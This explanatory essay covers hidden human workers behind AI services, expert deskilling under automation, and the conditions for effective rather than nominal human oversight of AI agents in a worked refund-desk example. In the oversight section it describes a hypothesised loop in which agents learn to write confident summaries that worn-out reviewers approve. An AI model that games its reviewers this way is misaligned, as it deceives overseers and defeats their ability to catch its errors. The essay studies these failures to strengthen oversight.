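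The household robot Neo depends heavily on human workers, and its maker, 1X, discloses this. 1X began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000 each, with deliveries planned for 2026, and told buyers that a remote employee could steer the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, who tried an early version, saw it do no chores on its own, so the escalation rate in her trial was close to 100%. Buyers who know about the operator can decide when a stranger may look around their homes through the robot's cameras. A company that hid its operators would take that choice away, and most people would probably mind this more than learning who had done the chores.

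### Ghost work

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call the hidden labor behind apps and AI "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that name. In one of their examples, a worker in India handles an exception for Uber. A driver has changed his appearance, the software can't match his new photograph to the one on file, and she has to decide within moments whether the two faces are the same. Her answer determines whether he can work that day, and neither knows who the other is.

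Gray and Suri studied workers in the United States and India on four platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, where companies post small tasks for anyone to take. They found that workers spent unpaid time looking for tasks and had little recourse if a client rejected their work or a platform closed their account. They also describe a "paradox of automation's last mile", in which each advance in AI creates new tasks that only people can do. If they are right, more services resemble the shopping company whose escalation rate gets stuck than the one whose rate falls to 5%.

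Pay on these platforms can be very low. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) tracked 2,676 workers and found median earnings of about $2 an hour, counting unpaid time. Only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Presto's order takers may have had steadier conditions, since Presto hired, trained and supervised them. The SEC's complaint against Saniger concerns investors' losses and doesn't include what Nate's contractors earned.

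Concealment also makes the work harder to do well. A refund desk employee can phone a customer to ask which size she meant, but a worker pretending to be software can't. The hidden worker also has to be quick. Saniger allegedly told one fund that Nate processed an order in ten seconds on average, and no person can choose a size and type in an address and card number that fast.

### What outsiders can't tell

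When a company hides its workers, outsiders can't tell how well the software works alone. Suppose people complete 70% of a service's orders and get 1% of them wrong, while the software completes the easiest 30% and gets 2% wrong. Customers see an error rate of 1.3% and attribute it to the software. If the company then removes the workers and the software gets 30% of the harder orders wrong, the overall error rate rises to almost 22%. A regulator or buyer who approved the service because of its 1.3% error rate would have relied on a figure that doesn't apply to the software alone.

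The SEC's cases against Saniger and Presto address only part of this problem, because they protect investors. If a company told its investors about the workers but didn't tell its customers, neither case would be much of a precedent.

Asking for the escalation rate isn't enough either, as the fund that asked Saniger found out. Refusing to answer doesn't show that a company is hiding workers, since Waymo also refuses and isn't generally suspected of secretly driving its cars from an office. Outsiders could instead run a test that is hard to fake, such as placing 500 orders at once from accounts the company doesn't know. Software may finish in minutes, while 50 people who take six minutes per order need an hour. The test only works if the testers are anonymous, because a test by anyone on Nate's VIP list would have failed to expose its workers.

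An investor can also compare the contractors' hours with the number of orders. A service with the refund desk's volume, escalation rate and handling time needs about 50 hours of human work a day. If the contractors bill for 700 hours a day, the other 650 need an explanation. It may be an innocent one, such as data labeling, so the investor would need to see a sample of the work and find out whether a customer was waiting for it.

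## Training experts when agents do the junior work

A company that openly employs exception handlers still has to find people who can do the job. The refund desk needs someone who can tell from a photograph whether a cracked boiler was damaged in transit or had a manufacturing fault. That person probably learned to do this by settling thousands of ordinary claims, which the agents now settle.

Several economists worry about who will replace today's experts. They argue that people acquire the judgment needed for hard cases by working through routine ones. Because agents now take the routine cases, fewer people will acquire that judgment, but companies will still need some who have it.

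Knowledge exceptions clearly require judgment, but authority exceptions require less of it, since a manager can approve a valid $1,200 refund without ever having worked at the desk. It is less clear whether judgment has to come from routine work. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that early-career professionals develop judgment by struggling with methods, data and cases, and that AI cuts this struggle short. But not every routine case teaches something, and someone who matches 5,000 customers to their zip codes learns little after the first 100.

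The number of new experts a company needs also matters. At six minutes a request, the desk would need about 167 people without agents, but with them it needs eight. If exception handlers stay for ten years on average, the company has to replace 0.8 of them a year. If training takes two years and half the trainees are unsuitable, about three trainees at a time are enough. The company can manage without a large junior staff, but it needs a reason to pay three people for work that agents do for cents.

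### Juniors who never learn and experts who forget

Experts can also lose skills they already have. The classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem among operators of automated plants. Operators who only monitor a process lose the fine control they once had, and people are slower to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

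Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. An expert's skill may fade within months, but practice may restore it. A lack of trained juniors causes no trouble until the current experts leave, and training replacements then takes years.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the refund desk. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the process. Each of the desk's eight handlers decides about 60 cases a day, so they are unlikely to forget how. The danger that they will forget grows as the agents improve and the cases become rare, which is why she thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

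### Paying for training with work

Juniors have traditionally paid for their training by doing dull work for less than it was worth. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens when AI does that work instead. Their central result is that training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone.

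A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time, taking her knowledge with her. The firm keeps her by always having more to teach. If she discounts the future by 20% a year, she will stay as long as the value of her knowledge grows by 20% a year. So if she is to become a full expert after *T* years, she has to start at the level that 20% growth turns into full expertise by then. With *r* for the discount rate:

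starting output = expert's output × *e*^(−*rT*)

firm's gain = *T* × starting output

The gain is this simple because the trainee's output grows at the same rate at which the firm discounts it. Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the trainee starts at a lower level. The best length is *T* = 1/*r*, or five years, and the trainee then starts at 1/*e*, or 37%, of an expert's output.

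Suppose AI can do all work up to some level almost for free. If that level is below 37% of an expert's output, the bargain between the firm and the trainee doesn't change. If it is higher, the firm has to immediately train her past it, which leaves less knowledge to sell her and shortens the training.

| AI's level, as a share of an expert's output | Expert's output / AI's | Length of training | Firm's gain, in years of an expert's output |
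|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.72 or more | 5.0 years | 1.84 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.5 years | 1.73 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 0.89 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 3 months | 0.24 |

If recruiting and supervising a trainee costs the firm one year of an expert's output, training is profitable only in the first two rows.

AI can also raise what an expert produces. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between this ceiling and the floor that AI sets for beginners. If AI reaches 80% of an expert's old output but also doubles what an expert can do, the ratio of ceiling to floor is 2.5. The firm then gains 3.67 years of an old expert's output, twice as much as before, even though the ratio is below *e* (about 2.72). A ratio below *e* therefore removes the guarantee that training will survive, but doesn't prove that it will collapse. In *AI and the Future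 of Talent* (2025), Garicano overstates the rule by saying that apprenticeships are safe "only if" the ratio exceeds *e*.

The model is probably too optimistic for the refund desk. It counts all of a trainee's output as a gain, which makes sense where there is always more work to do. At a desk with a fixed number of requests, a trainee who is barely better than the agents adds almost nothing.

Rivals can also hire away the people a firm trains. Suppose the shop spends $180,000 training an exception handler, which makes her worth $50,000 a year more to any online shop. A rival that paid nothing for her training can offer her a $40,000 raise and still gain $10,000 a year. If the shop matches the offer, it needs 18 years to recover its costs. Each shop would therefore rather hire trained people than train them, although they all need somebody to do the training. The economist Gary Becker identified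 this problem for general skills, meaning those useful to many employers. The shop has more reason to teach what only it can use, such as the quirks of its own warehouse records.

*The AI Becker problem*, by Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains that juniors at professional firms used to bring in revenue while they learned, so firms could afford to train them even if they later left. A law firm could bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for her training and hope that she stays. Garicano suggests that competitors could share the cost, or that governments could pay part of it, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wages during certified training.

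### Who learns from whom

Expertise could decline even if no junior jobs disappeared. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who each work for one expert, learn what she knows and become experts themselves. Good practice spreads because the best experts each train several novices.

Suppose novices grow as skilled as the expert they work for. If six work for an expert with a skill of 100 and four for one with a skill of 60, the next generation's average skill is 84. Then automation means the best expert needs only three novices. The other three go to work for an expert with a skill of 40, who couldn't afford novices before. All ten still have jobs, but the next generation's average skill is now 66. Output rises at first and then grows more slowly.

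The novices would pay to stay with the best expert if they could. But they have no savings, wages can't fall below zero, and a bank won't lend against knowledge that it can't repossess. They can offer the expert only their work, which automation makes less valuable.

If automation instead saves the best expert so much supervision time that she takes on more novices, growth speeds up. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the more pessimistic case better, but says there is little direct evidence on where displaced novices go.

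Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop" for the whole economy, which is one reason they expect verification to become scarce. In their model, the stock of human experience changes as follows:

change in experience = *δ* × education^*γ* × (practice + *σ* × simulated practice)^(1−*γ*) − *d* × experience

Here *δ* is how fast people learn, *γ* is the weight of theory relative to practice, *σ* is how effective simulated practice is compared with real practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience is lost as people forget or retire. Education and practice multiply each other, so no amount of education helps somebody who never practices. If *γ* is 0.3, cutting practice by 90% cuts the inflow of new experience by 80%. If people replace every lost hour with simulation that is half as effective, the inflow falls by 34%.

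Those values are invented, since Catalini and colleagues don't measure *γ* or *σ*. The equation also assumes much of its conclusion. It counts only routine work and simulation as practice, so eight people who decide 500 difficult refunds a day gain no experience from them. That is hard to believe, and it contradicts Bainbridge's point about frequent alarms. In the model, experts' decisions also become training data that lets agents settle similar cases later, so if the desk loses experts, it may also need fewer of them.

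### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced AI to detect adenomas. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

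The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. Other factors might, because nobody assigned patients or periods at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors may find less. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centers with higher starting rates. Those centers may have had more skill to lose, or they may have had an unusually good quarter followed by a normal one.

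A Norwegian trial did not find that doctors lost skill after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI detection tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool. Without it they fell back to 36.3%, which was no better than their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients, so the trial didn't show that using the tool had taught them to find more polyps on their own.

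Three of the beginners did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so their results are uncertain. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the one in the Polish study, but they allow for a smaller loss. The Norwegian study also lacked a randomized control group and counted polyps instead of adenomas. In both studies, the doctors still performed every examination themselves. Someone whose agents do the whole job gets far less practice, so neither study shows how much skill that person would lose.

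### Programmers, surgeons and entry-level jobs

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial for Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that may be due to chance. Developers who asked the AI to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the more curious developers may simply have learned more. The quiz came right after the task, so the trial doesn't show how much either group remembered months later.

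Matt Beane's fieldwork shows how juniors can lose practice without losing their jobs. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he spent two years observing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs extra hands, so trainees help and gradually do more. With a robot, the surgeon can do nearly everything alone, and trainees mostly watched. A minority became competent anyway by specializing early, rehearsing with videos and simulators, and operating near the limit of their ability with little supervision. The robots didn't make decisions, but like AI agents, they let a supervisor get the work done without a junior.

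Using payroll records, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to Garicano, their 2025 figures showed losses where AI automates tasks but not where it assists people. Another study that Garicano summarizes found that companies adopting AI cut junior employment mainly by hiring more slowly, and promoted more of the juniors they already had.

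The cause is still in dispute. Employers were also correcting for having hired too many people in 2021, and Garicano mentions a study from Brazil that doesn't fit the pattern. In 2025 he wrote in Silicon Continent that unemployment among new American graduates had risen 30% since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers, and called this the weakest kind of evidence about AI. Even if AI explains the whole gap, most of these jobs still exist, and employment figures don't show how much the people doing them are learning.

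### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They mean a lasting loss of skill, unlike a lapse of attention late in a shift, which may disappear after a break. People who rely on agents get less practice at looking for evidence, doubting answers and working through problems, which are the skills oversight needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on the approvals of worn-out reviewers, and the agents learn to write confident summaries that such reviewers accept.

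This position paper has no experiment of its own and draws on research into automation, reports from programmers and studies of people who use AI for their own work. One of those studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that helps little in predicting whether people who review refunds will get worse at it. A direct test would compare reviewers who had overseen agents for months with colleagues who had kept doing the work. The endoscopy studies come closest to this test, but their results disagree. Skills plausibly fade when people stop using them, but the evidence doesn't show that overseeing agents causes the loss, and nobody has demonstrated the feedback loop.

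Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize. This difference explains why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

### Ways to keep people in practice

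Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators. Aviation uses both methods. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practiced them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. An exception handler's work is all mental, so an occasional hour of routine practice may not be enough to maintain her skills.

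The shop could cheaply build a refund simulator from old claims with known outcomes. Trainees would decide each claim before seeing the original decision and what happened. The simulator could include many more rare cases than a trainee would meet in a normal month. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody knows about, and she recommended teaching general strategies for such faults. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, and retraining for reviewers who miss planted errors, but they haven't tested either with people who oversee agents.

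In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had practiced without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, but the students who used it did no better in the exam than those who had practiced without AI.

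In a study of 5,179 customer-support workers by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34%. During software failures, workers still did better than before they had the assistant, which suggests that they had learned something. But they answered customers themselves, with the AI suggesting replies, and an autonomous agent would take over that junior work.

The refund desk could also reserve some routine work for people. Trainees could handle a random 200 of the 10,000 daily requests without seeing the agents' answers. That would take 20 hours a day, enough work for about three people, which is the number of trainees the desk needs. An experienced handler would settle the cases where a trainee and an agent disagree. These comparisons could replace the daily audit, because they reveal the agents' errors as well as the trainees'. Mitchell and colleagues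 recommend a similar approach, moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, but they haven't tested it either.

At $40 an hour, the reserved work costs $800 a day, $400 more than the audit it replaces. That comes to about $146,000 a year, or roughly $180,000 for each handler the desk has to replace, not counting the time experienced staff spend on supervision. At that price, the shop would still rather hire someone a rival has trained.

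## What makes human oversight more than nominal

Human oversight is nominal when outcomes would be the same without it, even if the company has trained excellent exception handlers. The records may still be full of their approvals, and nominal oversight can look stricter than real oversight in the company's own figures.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as mainly a way to reduce risk and ask what a person needs in order to reduce it. She needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control means she can choose an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles lacks it if so little happens that her mind inevitably wanders, however much she wants to do the job well.

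The conditions are deliberately vague, because knowledge that is enough for overseeing refunds may be far too little for medicine. A company that wants to know whether it meets the conditions has to find something to measure.

**Power.** Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that appear to work but don't, such as a broken stop button or a review decision that the workplace ignores. The refund desk can count how often people change an agent's proposal and how many of those changes take effect. It can also have a handler stop an agent once a month and time how long that takes.

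If a system escalates 500 of 10,000 cases to people, their authority over those 500 doesn't give them control over the other 9,500. Somebody also needs the authority to send more cases to people, so the organization should record how long it takes to change the escalation rule after an audit finds a problem.

The simplest measures of a reviewer's access are the minutes available per case and the records the reviewer can open. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts were told that university rules required a person to check an AI's grading. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline answers. The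 workshops collected opinions and didn't count the errors the experts missed.

**Self-control.** If reviewers catch far fewer planted errors in the last hour of a shift than in the first, the shift is too long or the work is too dull.

**Intentions** are the hardest to measure, but the shop can examine what it rewards and how much trouble it causes people who disagree with the agent. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify oneself may sharpen attention, but that a reviewer who has to file a report for every override may leave wrong decisions alone. A desk where approving takes one click and rejecting takes a five-field form discourages rejections.

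A low catch rate doesn't show which condition is missing. To find out, the shop could give some reviewers twice the time and better records. If they then catch many more errors, the problem was access. If only a bonus helps, the problem was probably their intentions.

### Two desks with ten people each

Suppose two shops each receive 10,000 requests a day and use the same agents, which would get 340 of the requests wrong without human review. Each shop employs ten reviewers, who together work 60 hours a day.

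The first shop runs its refund desk as before, so reviewers decide 500 escalated cases and audit 200 finished ones. The second shop's agents escalate 3,600 cases, and reviewers spend one minute on each. If a reviewer there rejects a payment, the payment goes on a supervisor's list, and the system pays it unless the supervisor confirms the rejection within an hour. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Measure | Effective desk | Nominal desk |
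|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Agents' proposals that reviewers change | 30% | 1% |
| Power | Changes that take effect | All | One in three |
| Power | Time to stop an agent | One minute, by any reviewer | Two days, through the supplier |
| Access | Time and records for each case | Six minutes, with payment and warehouse records | One minute, with the agent's summary |
| Self-control | Planted errors caught in the first and last hours | 70% and 65% | 20% and 8% |
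| Intentions | What managers reward | Right decisions | Cases closed per hour |

Suppose 250 of the 340 errors at the second desk are among the cases it escalates. Reviewers notice about 36 of them, and about 12 rejections take effect. At the first desk, 150 errors are among the escalated cases and reviewers leave about ten wrong answers, so they prevent about 140. The auditors find another three. The same wages therefore prevent 143 errors a day at the first desk and 12 at the second, even though people see only 5% of the first desk's cases and 36% of the second's.

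The first desk still lets about 187 silent errors through every day. It is effective only if the shop uses the three errors that the auditors find to correct the agents' instructions or escalate more cases of that kind.

The share of decisions changed is useful for comparing these two desks because they use the same agents. On its own it is a poor measure, because the share can be low when the agents are good or high when the reviewers are bad. American judges often override the recommendations of risk-assessment software, mostly to detain people the software would release. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The shop therefore has to recheck a sample of the changes to find out how many were improvements.

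### Can a requirement for oversight make things worse?

The evidence on judges comes from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), the best-known critique of human oversight requirements. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a flawed system.

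Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, but it upheld Loomis' sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green replies that the score has no use if it never changes a decision, and that if it does, the court's worries about errors and bias return. He sees little evidence for accepting the tool with human oversight if the court wouldn't accept it without oversight.

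The second refund desk could serve the same purpose. A manager who wants to raise the agents' payment limit can point out that people review more than a third of all cases, and would probably win the argument against a colleague who had no figures on caught errors.

Sterz and colleagues answer that it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. Green's survey includes an exception to his pessimism, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence concerns people who receive a prediction and decide whether to follow it, whereas exception handling gives people mainly the cases where the system is unsure. Green similarly proposes leaving decisions that need little discretion mostly to the algorithm, if it is trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement could make those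 decisions worse.

His objection about accountability is harder to answer. Better reviewers would prevent more errors, but they would also make it easier to defend a system that nobody should use, such as one that applies a refund policy designed to cheat customers. Checking that the agents apply the policy accurately doesn't make it fairer.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm. The experiment also makes sense for an online shop, which has little reason to seek public approval. If reviewers miss most planted errors in a trial, the shop can't count the reviewers as a safeguard, and it should lower the agents' limits or improve the reviewers' working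 conditions before launch.

### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers whose oversight is only nominal can't prevent much, but they can take the blame for the company when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest person, who had limited control over the technology.

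Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and managers had put off fixing a filter that had caused trouble for weeks. Even so, headlines blamed human error. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in safety features. The safety driver had also been looking down.

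Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, and she accepts that society has to hold people responsible because it can't usefully hold a machine responsible. She also describes a case in which the blame fell on the manufacturer instead. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the software, and the technician had no way to see that the machine had failed. So blame tends to fall on the operator when an accident is sudden and public, and when she seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

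When a reviewer approves a wrong payment, the log shows her name and the word "approved", but probably not that she had one minute and only the agent's summary. If the log also recorded how long she spent, which records she could open and how many cases were waiting, it would be much harder to blame her alone.

The four conditions give a fairer way to assign blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three (power, knowledge and self-control) make a person morally responsible, so someone who lacks any of them isn't responsible for the result. At the nominal desk, most of the responsibility belongs to the manager who decided on one minute per case. More than one person can be responsible. A reviewer at the other desk who has six minutes per case and never opens the payment record can't blame her manager.

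People without real control seem to notice that they lack it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one. Their feelings don't show whom an employer or a court would blame. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" over it, and Elish reports that courts have upheld this even as automation has taken over most of the flying.

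### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires companies using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

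Sterz and colleagues call the list in Article 14 a loose collection. It covers power and access fairly well but has little on intentions, and it includes the system's output but not its input. The nominal desk could satisfy most of the list, since its reviewers have a reject button, a procedure for stopping agents and perhaps a training slide on automation bias. The desk should still fail the general requirement that oversight be effective, but a court would have to decide what "effective" means.

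The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. The refund desk would probably never fall under these rules, since customer refunds aren't among the high-risk fields that Cuatrecasas lists.

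EU data protection law restricts decisions with significant effects on a person that are "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions such as explicit consent. Green reports that European and British regulators have advised that a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the system too often. The advice is meant to catch rubber-stamping, but Green objects that it rewards disagreement whether or not the disagreement improves decisions.

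The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks and insurers, issued guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Requirements on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle in October 2028. The November 2025 draft proposed human oversight, testing and monitoring in proportion to the risk, according to Fintech News Singapore. The Business Times describes a separate MAS framework for AI agents, which covers how institutions authorize, record and escalate agents' actions.

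These rules are unlikely to catch a system that escalates too little, unless an inspector asks for the right figure. Suppose a manager makes the first desk's agents escalate 250 cases instead of 500, although the agents haven't improved. The remaining reviewers still have six minutes a case, can override the agent and catch planted errors, so every measure of their work looks as good as before. But if the 250 cases that no longer reach them include 75 errors, the error rate among finished cases rises from 2% to 2.7%.

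Only a random audit of finished cases would show this, and with 200 cases a day it would take two to three weeks to distinguish the new rate from a well-established old one. An inspector could ask for such an audit because overseers should be able to detect malfunctions under Article 14, or because Singapore demands monitoring. If an agent refuses a loan on its own, the bank may have to explain under data protection law why no person took part, even though the agent saw no reason to escalate. But the bank could avoid this problem by having somebody approve every refusal in a few seconds.

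A minimum escalation rate wouldn't be a good substitute, because the right rate depends on how good the agents are, and agents could meet the minimum by escalating easy cases. A better rule would require companies to publish the error rate among finished cases beside the escalation rate, or at least show both to regulators.

### When the agents know more

In a knowledge hierarchy, the person at the top is there because she can solve problems the others can't. If the agents know more than she does about every kind of case, that reason disappears. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that companies adopt AI to overcome human imperfections and then appoint the same imperfect people to supervise it. Green thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one, so a person who predicts less well than the AI would be even less suited to overseeing it.

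Other reasons for putting a person in charge don't depend on that person knowing more. A client usually knows less law than her lawyer, but she decides whether to settle because the money and the dispute are hers. Likewise, a shop owner can set a $500 limit on refunds by agents that understand refunds better than he does. Ownership is a good reason to give the owner the last word, but a weaker reason to give it to a hired reviewer, whose authority comes only from the owner. It also gives the customer no say, even though the money may be rightfully hers, so she needs some other protection, such as a right to reach a person or go to court.

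Responsibility is another reason for human oversight, since dismissing or fining software has no useful effect. But if being responsible requires knowledge, it would be unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for an answer she couldn't judge. She and her managers can still be responsible for choosing the agent, limiting what it may do, checking its record and stopping it in time. Putting a person's name beside every answer would only provide someone to blame when the system fails.

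People can oversee an agent whose answers they can't judge, but only for some kinds of danger. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer needs only enough knowledge to notice a risk and know what would reduce it. A factory worker who sees a robot arm swinging toward a colleague can press the stop button without knowing how to weld. A reviewer who doesn't understand a boiler's fault report can still see that an agent is about to pay the same claim twice, or that a payment can't be reversed.

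A reviewer's opinions about the answers can help even if she knows less than the agent. Suppose the agent is right about 99% of claims and the reviewer about 95%, each claim is either valid or not, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 claims they would disagree about 59 times, and the agent would be right in about 50 of those. If she overrode it every time, errors would rise from 10 to 50. If the shop instead investigated each disagreement, perhaps by phoning the customer, it would find nearly all of the agent's ten errors.

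That takes a lot of work, because she has to decide all 1,000 claims without seeing the agent's answers, and the shop needs some way to settle the disagreements. Their mistakes are also usually related, since a claim that confuses the agent may well confuse her. Still, the example shows that a less knowledgeable overseer should have the power to hold a case and demand more evidence, but often not to replace the answer. Sterz and colleagues cite research that fits this, in which a system gave people a short list of answers that was very likely to include the right one. On some tasks, the results were better when people had to choose from the list.

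If the overseer has no opinion worth comparing with the agent's, she can judge the agent by its results, as a patient judges a surgeon by how earlier patients fared. This works where results arrive quickly and anyone can recognize a failure, such as a repaired boiler that still leaks. It works badly for refused loans, because the bank never learns whether the applicants would have repaid. It hardly works for rare, irreversible mistakes, because a good record over 1,000 cases is weak evidence about something that happens once in 10,000.

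In those last cases, adding a reviewer who can't recognize the mistake gives the company an approval but no protection. It would do better to make the action reversible, delay it until more evidence arrives, or limit the damage one decision can do. If none of these is possible, the owner can still decide whether to accept the risk, but should do so knowing that nobody is checking the answer.
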